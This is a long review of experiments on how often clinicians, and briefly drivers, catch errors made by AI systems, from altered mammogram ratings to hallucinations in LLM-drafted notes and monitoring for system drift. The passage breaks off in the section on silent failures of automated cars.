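Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that wrong AI readings mislead doctors, but most found higher catch rates than the 20% to 46% in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the closest comparison, a mammography experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. They shifted 30% of an AI's ratings of 200 mammograms by one category. Six breast radiologists followed the altered rating in 36% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision and in 34% when they saw it afterwards, so they resisted about two-thirds of the wrong ratings.

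The results differ partly because Pesapane's team counted how often radiologists followed the AI, whereas Dratsch and colleagues counted how often radiologists chose exactly the right category. Pesapane's radiologists had also read every mammogram without AI at least a month earlier, which may have helped them.

Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, did about as well. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without an AI. The AI failed to recognise six of the 39 invasive cancers. The eight pathologists therefore had 48 chances to catch a miss, and they caught 29, or 60%. In the other 19 readings they missed the cancer too, but in only about five of those had the same pathologist found it without the AI, so they would have made most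 of these mistakes anyway. Across all the cancers, the pathologists detected 83% without the AI and 89% with it.

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a study of X-rays of children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. This shows that experts can overrule real software with good judgment, but it isn't a catch rate, because it leaves out the AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

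Newer work also supports the finding that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. Commercial software had marked false aneurysms on half of the scans. The three least experienced readers rated those spots "certainly absent" 63% of the time without the software, but only 23% of the time with it. With the software, they also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these spots instead of 9. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly absent" rating 63% of the time with or without the software. Some of the least experienced readers' ratings may only have moved from "certainly" to "likely" absent, which is more a loss of confidence than a wrong diagnosis. These readers also had the most to gain from the software,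 which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast among 20 trainee radiologists, who read written descriptions of breast scans together with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was badly wrong, early trainees' share of correct management decisions fell from 77% to 45%, while advanced trainees' share fell only from 91% to 89%. The British screening readers' detection rate fell by 32 points despite their long careers, which suggests that experience offers less protection when the AI misses something.

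These experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, not how good current AI is. Researchers invented the advice in the experiments by Dratsch, Gaube, Bernstein and their colleagues, and Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their test with images that the software got wrong. Deferring to good advice can be valuable. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency department physicians only correct AI readings of chest X-rays. When physicians had overlooked a subtle collapsed lung, the AI's alert led them to order a CT scan 62% of the time.

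Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. The rate of cancers found between screenings was no higher with AI support. Radiologists may well have accepted some of the AI's errors, but radiologists and AI together still found more cancer than standard double reading did.

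### Why are wrong readings harder to catch than extreme doses?

An intensive care doctor who sees a recommended dose almost twelve times the current one can recognise the danger from the number alone. But a radiologist has to examine the image to tell a wrong BI-RADS category from a right one, and Pesapane's team shifted the category by one so that the error would not be obvious.

Some errors on scans are much easier to see than others. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny deposits and only 21% of those about benign masses. Since the catch rate varied threefold with the same readers and software, a single figure for "radiologists" can't be very informative.

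The ambiguity of the case also matters. The six cancers that the pathology AI missed were on slides with damaged tissue, awkward cuts or unusual growth patterns, which also made them hard for people to read. A doctor who is unsure has little reason to prefer their own impression to the AI's. Doctors had little reason to be unsure about the extreme doses.

The third difference is how far a doctor can check the AI's answer independently. Intensive care doctors could compare the AI's suggested dose with the patient's blood pressure, test results and current treatment, and had already chosen a dose of their own. A radiologist in these experiments usually had only the image that the AI had supposedly read. Radiologists could check a false finding by looking closely at the spot the AI had marked, but checking for a missed abnormality means searching the whole image, which is as much work as reading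 it without AI. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often overlook disease.

The advanced trainees' resistance to wrong risk estimates fits this account. The descriptions told them what was on the scan, so they only had to know what such findings usually mean to check the AI's estimate.

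The intensive care doctors also had an easier question, whether they would stop a dose. Most of the imaging experiments required readers to give the correct category or diagnosis, so some of the gap reflects the difference between detecting an error and correcting it. Radiologists in a hospital can often check more than the experiments allowed. Bernstein and colleagues provided only frontal X-rays and no medical history, and Sossavi and colleagues left out earlier mammograms, which help readers tell a new growth from a harmless feature that has been there for years.

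## Can supervisors notice that a system has started to fail?

Most clinicians don't seem to notice when an AI becomes unreliable, at least if nobody tells them which of its outputs were right. The most direct evidence is an experiment that Schlicker and colleagues at the University of Marburg published in November 2026. Their AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% over 40 heart recordings, and only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting.

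Noticing that a system is failing is a different task from catching a single error, because the doctor has to infer an error rate from a run of cases rather than compare one output with one patient. Someone can do either without the other. For example, a radiologist may correct three bad readings in a morning but blame each on a difficult image, while a manager who can't read a scan may see from a rise in complaints that something is wrong.

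The difference matters because a supervisor who catches a constant share of errors misses more of them as the system gets worse. The supervisor in the earlier example, who missed 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs, would miss 200 if the system were wrong half the time. A supervisor who notices the change can become more suspicious of every output or stop using the system.

### Why a working system becomes unreliable

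An AI model learns from past data and can lose accuracy when new data differ. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists new scanners, changed imaging protocols and shifts in the patient population among the causes. A new batch of reagents or a different analyser can also change laboratory data, according to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*.

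A system can fail because of faulty input, such as a badly positioned X-ray or a blood result in the wrong units. It can also fail because of a cyberattack or a fault in the software around the model, for instance when an update changes how that software prepares the data. In all these cases the outputs may look the same as before, which makes the failure silent.

Nobody knows how often medical products deteriorate in this way. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. The paper warns that this figure does not predict what share of pathology tools will deteriorate.

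### The Marburg experiment

The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors training under supervision and 11 experienced physicians. They were told in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had two visual displays of each sound and could replay the recording as often as they liked.

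The recordings came in four blocks of ten, with five normal recordings in each. The researchers edited the AI's verdicts so that nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's verdict before they heard the sound. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the verdict and could revise. Making them answer first, a technique called cognitive forcing, also provided a baseline for their unaided performance. All participants rated their confidence in every classification and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the system.

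Participants' average accuracy after seeing the AI's verdicts fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 90%. In the other three blocks, when the AI was less accurate, they beat it but did worse than participants had done before seeing its verdicts. That unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the experiment.

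In the last block, every AI verdict was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they rejected the verdict. Accuracy was therefore the same as the catch rate, which was 58% (280 of 480 cases). Random guessing would have caught about half. Participants who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer each time.

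Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not help people catch its errors. Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to, because earlier experiments had found that cognitive forcing could reduce over-reliance. In the last block, however, the group that answered first caught 52% of the errors, while the group that saw the verdict first caught 65%. Individual scores varied so widely that the true effect in that block could plausibly be anything from a 2-point benefit to a 27-point harm. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit in this task, but weak evidence that answering first makes people worse at catching errors.

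After the experiment, 12.5% of participants said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether the system had changed, 37.5% said that its reliability had fallen. The second figure may be too high, since asking the question hints that there was something to notice.

### Why was the decline so hard to notice?

The participants got no feedback on their answers, so their main clue was how often the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a doctor is right in a share *a* of cases and the AI in a share *r*, and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

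agreement = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

A doctor who is right 75% of the time would agree with a 90% reliable AI in 70% of cases, which means about three disagreements in a block of ten. At the reliabilities of the next three blocks, agreement would be 55%, 50% and 25%, or four or five disagreements, then five, then seven or eight. Ordinary variation could easily hide the early changes. The last jump is large, but a disagreement doesn't show whether the doctor or the AI is wrong. If the doctor is only guessing (*a* = 0.5), agreement stays at 50% whatever the AI's reliability, so the doctor can't learn anything about the AI from it.

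In practice, disagreement is often a weaker clue than this, because doctors often get the same cases wrong as the software, and when both make the same mistake, they agree.

The participants may have taken the disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes. In the group that answered first, confidence in the first answer was significantly lower by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

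This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the AI's verdict fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants rated their trust less often than their confidence, and the trust ratings varied more, so an equal decline would have been harder to detect in trust.

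All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or harder recordings could in principle explain the falling scores, but both are unlikely because unaided accuracy stayed steady and the researchers had matched the blocks' difficulty in a pilot study. The fixed order also meant that no participant started with the unreliable AI, so the experiment can't show how much the results depended on the AI making a good first impression.

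The mismatched pictures are a bigger problem for interpreting the last block, because they could have alerted participants to the failure or confused them. Unaided answers to the same mismatched recordings were about as accurate as before, which counts against confusion. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong verdicts.

A real system would also rarely fall to 0% within 40 cases. A slower decline would be less obvious, though clinicians would have more cases in which to notice it.

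### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors on a ward often find out what happened to their patients, which should help them recognise a bad system. Vinas and colleagues tested whether it does in two experiments, mentioned earlier, with 223 people on an online survey platform who said they were doctors.

The researchers asked participants to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients, half of whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive to the drug and half only slightly sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

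In the first experiment, with 105 participants, the drug worked. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with it and a 20% chance without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 participants, the drug did nothing, and patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

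| Drug | AI's label | Share of patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Worked | Slightly sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Did nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Did nothing | Slightly sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the participants' own choices made the false labels look true. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. Anyone who compared recovery rates by label would have concluded the AI was right. To find the mistake, participants had to compare only the patients they had treated, who recovered equally often under both labels.

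That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, because about 70% of patients recovered in every group, treated or not. On average, participants left 19 of the 30 "slightly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. They still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for these patients. Participants who gave the drug to more of these patients tended to rate it higher. They may have credited it with recoveries that would have happened without it.

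In the first experiment, neither participants' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. Even after seeing all 60 outcomes, they rated its reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average.

Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had said that the classification was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. This is a good defence of the participants' first few treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing how 60 patients fared.

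The experiments also can't show that the AI caused the mistake, because they had no group without labels and no group whose labels came from a person. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among ordinary internet users without presenting the classification as the work of an AI, so the mistake may be a general weakness in how people learn from labelled cases. Because the labels were wrong from the start, the experiments tested whether doctors could discover an existing fault, whereas the Marburg participants had to notice a change.

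### Does clearer feedback help?

The Marburg participants never learned which of their answers were right. Participants in Vinas and colleagues' study learned every outcome, but one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a label is correct, because some patients recover without treatment and others don't recover with it. Feedback is much clearer when people learn after each case whether the AI was right.

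*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who got such feedback with people who did not. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a large language model that was instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. With feedback, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

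Even with feedback, people remained easy to mislead when they were unsure. In an experiment with 123 students, the last conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about. Among students whose adviser had just been wrong four times in a row, 61% still adopted its answer to that question.

People also take time to adjust. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed the judgements of 240 students who identified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. When its reliability changed without warning, their estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind. A simple model of this kind of learning is the delta rule:

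new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* sets the speed of learning. If *α* is 0.1 and the old estimate is 90%, one error lowers the estimate to 81%. If the aid's true reliability suddenly drops from 90% to 50%, the estimate will still average about 64% after ten more cases. The model that fitted the students best combined a slow learner with a fast one that took over after surprising results. Neither learner can update its estimate without knowing the outcomes, which the Marburg participants did not know.

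Decisions can get much worse before people adapt to a failing AI. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from a chess experiment in which the AI adviser's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 decisions. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five decisions, then recovered to 33% over the last five. The moves players chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline.

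Feedback doesn't always change trust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 online participants judged whether images were mostly orange or blue, with help from an automated assistant. The assistant's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for some participants and fell from 100% to 50% for others. Participants received feedback after every image, but trust did not follow reliability in either group. Those who started with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, which suggests that the good first impression in the Marburg experiment may have mattered. The ship experiments may have found more learning because they asked for a numerical forecast, whereas Holland and Neyedli asked whether participants agreed that they could trust the system.

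Clinicians who know that a system is unreliable may still be unable to pick out its errors. In the primary care experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, which had the 50% catch rate mentioned earlier, the health professionals learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and won or lost points accordingly. The AI was right in only 10 of the 21 cases. Trust declined over the session in one of the two sets of cases but not in the other. Participants could learn from the feedback that about half the recommendations were wrong, but they still had to judge each new one themselves.

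### What can a hospital see that one clinician cannot?

A hospital can pool cases from many clinicians, so it can detect changes too small for any one of them to notice. If an AI's reliability drops from 90% to 80%, the doctor in the earlier example will agree with it in 65% of cases instead of 70%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that change reliably takes about 1,400 cases from before the drop and as many from after it. A doctor who handles ten cases a day would need 140 working days to see that many after the drop, while twenty doctors working at the same rate would need seven days between them.

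The Marburg results show that combined records can reveal a change that few participants notice. In the last block, participants gave a different answer from the AI in 58% of cases. The published accuracy for the first block implies a rate of at most 29% there, so the group's override rate at least doubled.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested software for detecting such changes at two British hospital groups. The software checks whether incoming chest X-rays look unusual, whether the AI reports each finding more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex, and how often human readers accept the AI's output. None of these checks requires knowing the correct diagnosis. The unusual X-rays mostly had correctable problems with image quality, and the AI's outputs were largely stable.

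This was a feasibility study on stored X-rays, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software. The researchers did not introduce a known failure, so the study can't show how reliably the software would detect one.

Each kind of signal also misses some failures. In the last block of the Marburg experiment, the AI misclassified all ten recordings, calling the five normal ones abnormal and the five abnormal ones normal. It still reported abnormalities in half the cases, which was the correct rate, so a monitor that tracked only that rate would not have detected the failure.

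Tracking how often doctors agreed with the AI would have revealed that failure, but the agreement rate can also mislead. In the British study, readers at one site accepted more of the AI's outputs as the sessions went on, although nobody had updated the AI. Luis and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing automation bias. If doctors defer more to a system while it gets worse, the agreement rate may hardly change. Hospitals can avoid this problem by comparing the AI's output with answers that doctors recorded before seeing it. Answering first could help a hospital detect a failing system even if, as in Marburg, it doesn't help the individual doctor.

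*Validation is not enough*, a study of how clinical AI performs after hospitals adopt it, notes that the AI's predictions can change the treatment patients receive, which complicates any later reassessment based on their outcomes. A hospital that compared recovery rates under the two labels in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment could make the same mistake as the participants, even with data from more patients.

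A more direct check is to have experts examine a random sample of cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could regularly read some of the X-rays an AI has classified as normal. It calls adverse event reports insufficient on their own, because staff report so few of the problems that occur with medical devices.

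## Can clinicians find errors in text written by a language model?

Clinicians often miss most of the errors in text written by language models, but the share they miss varies widely with the kind of error. In the studies below, they caught from 16% of false statements in medical information to 82% of unsupported details in discharge papers. Hospitals use language models to draft visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients, and doctors consult them about diagnoses.

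### Why is text harder to check than a dose or a label?

A sepsis system recommends two numbers, and a mammography system gives a category or marks a spot. A visit note contains dozens of claims, and any of them may be wrong. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found a hallucination, the usual term for content that a language model makes up, in 1.47% of them. If such errors occurred independently, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contained at least one would be

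1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

A model that gets more than 98% of its sentences right could therefore make errors in more than a third of its notes. But errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower that share. Clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect the patient's care.

If a draft contains three errors and a doctor has an 80% chance of catching each one, the doctor will catch all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). The share of errors caught can therefore be much higher than the share of documents that end up correct.

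Doctors can rarely identify a false claim from its wording, because a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. An extreme dose stands out, but "no known drug allergies" is an ordinary sentence, and a doctor can tell that it is false only by checking the patient's record or remembering what the patient said. If the model leaves an allergy out, the doctor has no sentence to question and must notice the omission.

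A doctor who checks a language model's medical advice may have to check its reasoning as well as its facts. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides this work into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, checking that the model interpreted them correctly, and judging whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step is fairly quick, but the last may take as much work as reaching a conclusion without the AI.

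Even routine review takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half a day editing.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested how incorrect diagnostic advice from a language model affects doctors. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the design. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, as well as conventional reference sources.

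Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

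After statistical adjustment, physicians who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Ashoo gives the published accuracies as 76% with the planted errors and 90% without them. These match the preprint's figures for how often the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right.

The average gap understates the effect of bad advice, because only half of the cases contained any. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap in the affected cases was about 28 points. If we also assume that the roughly 30% of physicians who didn't consult the model were unaffected, the gap among those who did was about 40 points. These rough estimates suggest that physicians did much worse when they read a wrong recommendation.

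The trial does not measure how often physicians caught the planted errors, because a physician could reject an error and still lose marks. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect good advice helping the control group. A later section covers the dispute over whether the result shows automation bias. The trial also cannot show whether the AI course helped, because every physician had taken it. The course clearly did not fully protect them from the errors, and the same team later tested a behavioural nudge as a remedy.

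### False statements in medical information

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, junior clinicians in simulated encounters read medical information that GPT-4o had generated. According to Ashoo, they detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none.

The 13% of clinicians who found no false statements may not have been much more careless than the rest. If every clinician had the same 15.8% chance of noticing each false statement, about 13% would miss all 12 (0.842¹² ≈ 13%).

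Clinicians caught a small share of the hallucinations, and they were no better at catching them when the clinical stakes were higher.

Inexperience probably explains part of the low catch rate, and Ashoo cautions against applying that rate to experienced physicians. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because junior doctors in the Imperial sepsis simulation stopped 79% of unsafe doses. Those doses were extreme, and a researcher asked the doctors about them directly. A reader of medical text, by contrast, has to decide which of many plausible statements to check.

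More experienced doctors did better with draft messages to patients, but still missed most of the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies. Four contained errors, and the researchers checked whether physicians corrected them before "sending" the message. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each flawed draft, and only one physician corrected all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

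### Discharge papers in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, reports a trial with real patients instead of simulations. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, doctors assembled the discharge documents from standard templates, and for the other, they reviewed drafts from a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them in the AI group.

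Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 claims the model had added with no basis in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly.

The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. If we treat each error as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 61% to 93% for unsupported additions and 13% to 48% for wrong expansions.

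A doctor who has just treated a child may well recognise an invented symptom or test. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it is a plausible reading of something that really was in the notes. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. Once the model has written out one of these, the draft no longer shows that the abbreviation was ambiguous.

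The 82% catch rate for unsupported additions may also overstate how many errors the doctors recognised. They could have deleted some of the extra sentences as unnecessary, without realising that the sentences were unsupported.

Raters judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final physician-facing records to be seriously consequential, even though at least 16 wrong expansions and four unsupported additions had survived review. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted. Even if 5% of such records contained serious errors, a sample of that size would have a one-in-twenty chance of containing none. The trial took place at one hospital and did not follow the children's longer-term health. Families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups.

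### Why is the number of edits a poor measure of safety?

In the paediatric trial, doctors edited 83% of the AI drafts, but 73% of the wrong expansions remained after their review. A high edit rate therefore doesn't show that doctors are reviewing drafts carefully, because it combines caught errors, false overrides and changes of style, and excludes missed errors.

The number of edits a doctor makes can be a misleading measure of how carefully the doctor checks for errors. Suppose two doctors each review 50 drafts containing ten errors in total. The first rewords 45 drafts to suit a personal style and corrects two errors. The second changes only eight drafts but corrects an error in each, catching four times as many errors as the first.

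Editing habits do vary this much. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on 960 notes that software wrote after listening to clinic visits. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. The software may have made more mistakes in some specialties, but differences in taste and in the expected format could produce the same pattern. A fall in edits over time would be ambiguous too, like the rising acceptance of AI outputs in the British chest X-ray study.

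Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the model's unedited output with the final record. The comparison shows what doctors changed, but errors they missed appear in both versions. To find those errors, someone also has to check a sample of final records against the original notes or a recording of the visit.

### Which errors get through?

The studies with a catch rate used different readers, texts and definitions of a catch, so the comparison below is only approximate.

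| Error | Readers | Catch rate | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions to discharge drafts | Paediatric emergency doctors | 82% (18 of 22) | Yesil |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations in discharge drafts | Paediatric emergency doctors | 27% (6 of 22) | Yesil |
| Factual errors and omissions in replies to patients | Primary care physicians | About 33% | PcMED Project |
| False statements in medical information | Junior clinicians | 15.8% | Ashoo |

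The first two rows give the best comparison because the same doctors reviewed the same drafts. The type of error changed the catch rate threefold, as it did with mammograms, so a single catch rate for "AI text" means little unless the mix of errors in the test resembles the mix in practice.

Reviewers can be very good at finding conspicuous errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have found so many because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Language models make fewer such mistakes.

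The table has no separate figure for omissions, although they are the most common error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. It also reports that physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. *For the record*, however, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The simulation had only four flawed drafts, too few to settle the matter. But even if doctors catch every type of error equally well, most of the errors they miss will be omissions, because the models make so many of them.

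Hospitals could use a second language model to check the first, but current checkers have the same weakness in detecting omissions, to a much greater degree. Fox, who works for a company that evaluates AI, and colleagues removed, added or altered one fact in accurate notes, then gave the notes to other models with transcripts of the visits. A checker based on Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 91% of the notes with added or altered content, but only 20% of those with an omission and 2% of the accurate notes.

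The best of eight simple checkers built on a GPT model could barely distinguish notes with omissions from accurate ones. It passed one note that left out a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the accurate ones. Such a checker could help catch invented or altered details, but doctors would still have to look for most omissions themselves.

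### How far do newer models change the picture?

Qazi and colleagues' trial and the hallucination study both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the best models now make far fewer factual mistakes. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* tested newer models on questions about an inflamed pancreas. Reviewers found factual errors in none of GPT-5.4 Thinking's 24 answers, one answer each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and nine of the 24 from DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The paediatric hospital also used an open-weight model. Hospitals that run such models on their own computers can't assume that their error rate matches that of the leading commercial systems.

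Summarising a patient's stay is also harder than answering general questions about a single disease. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 omitted relevant information from 47% of the summaries, hallucinated in 42% and misstated real information in 10%. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. More recently, 11 hospital doctors at Stanford used a tool built on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks to summarise patients' stays. These summaries also had low potential for harm, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

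Commercial note-taking systems still make many mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three of them and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Many of the failures involved medicines or allergies. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination, which nobody could have carried out. But the share of sampled notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard used. Experts also disagree about individual errors. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which evaluators reached only moderate agreement on the type of a hallucination and the risk it posed.

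Doctors' own notes are imperfect too. When Fox and colleagues used AI to audit 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the visits, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was about nine. This is a strict test, because a good short note may leave out some of what was said. Still, an error in an AI draft is not enough to show that the draft is worse than what the doctor would have written.

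Newer models also still give unreliable references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* examined 88 of GPT-5's answers to questions from an orthopaedic surgery exam, half of them right and half wrong. References were fabricated or misrepresented in 50% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Since GPT-5 answered 78% of the full exam correctly, the rate across all its answers would be about 23%. A bad reference is a useful warning sign because it is more common in wrong answers. But half of the wrong answers had accurate references, so a doctor who completed only the first of Ashoo's three steps would have found no problem with them.

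None of these studies compared how many errors clinicians catch in text from older and newer models. The letter-search experiment suggests that the share they catch may fall as errors become rarer, but patients could still be better off. For example, if an older model gets 50 of every 1,000 statements wrong and a doctor catches a third of those errors, about 33 remain. If a newer model gets only ten wrong and the doctor catches 16%, about eight remain. The doctor reads the same amount of text in both cases, but removes about 17 of the older model's errors and fewer than two of the newer model's.

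## Do drivers step in when an automated car fails without warning?

Most drivers step in, but a sizeable minority do not, even when they are looking at the danger. In test-track experiments that researchers at Volvo Cars published in 2018, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle that their car made no attempt to avoid. The catch rate of 72% was lower than the 83% for extreme drug doses in the intensive care simulation. The drivers had about three seconds to react, whereas a doctor who doubts a dose can stop and think.

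### What partial automation asks of the driver

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road. This is Level 2 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2 systems. Under the SAE definition, the driver must supervise continuously and remains responsible for the driving (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*).

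*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes how an automated car can fail silently, without warning the driver, for example by misclassifying an object or following the wrong road marking. Some researchers use "silent failure" only for malfunctions, and use "system limitation" when the car meets an obstacle it was never designed to detect. In both cases, the driver must see the hazard, understand that the car will not deal with it, decide to act, and steer or brake in time.

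Whether a reaction is fast enough depends on the situation. Mole and colleagues therefore measured how much time drivers had left when they took over:

time left = time available − reaction time

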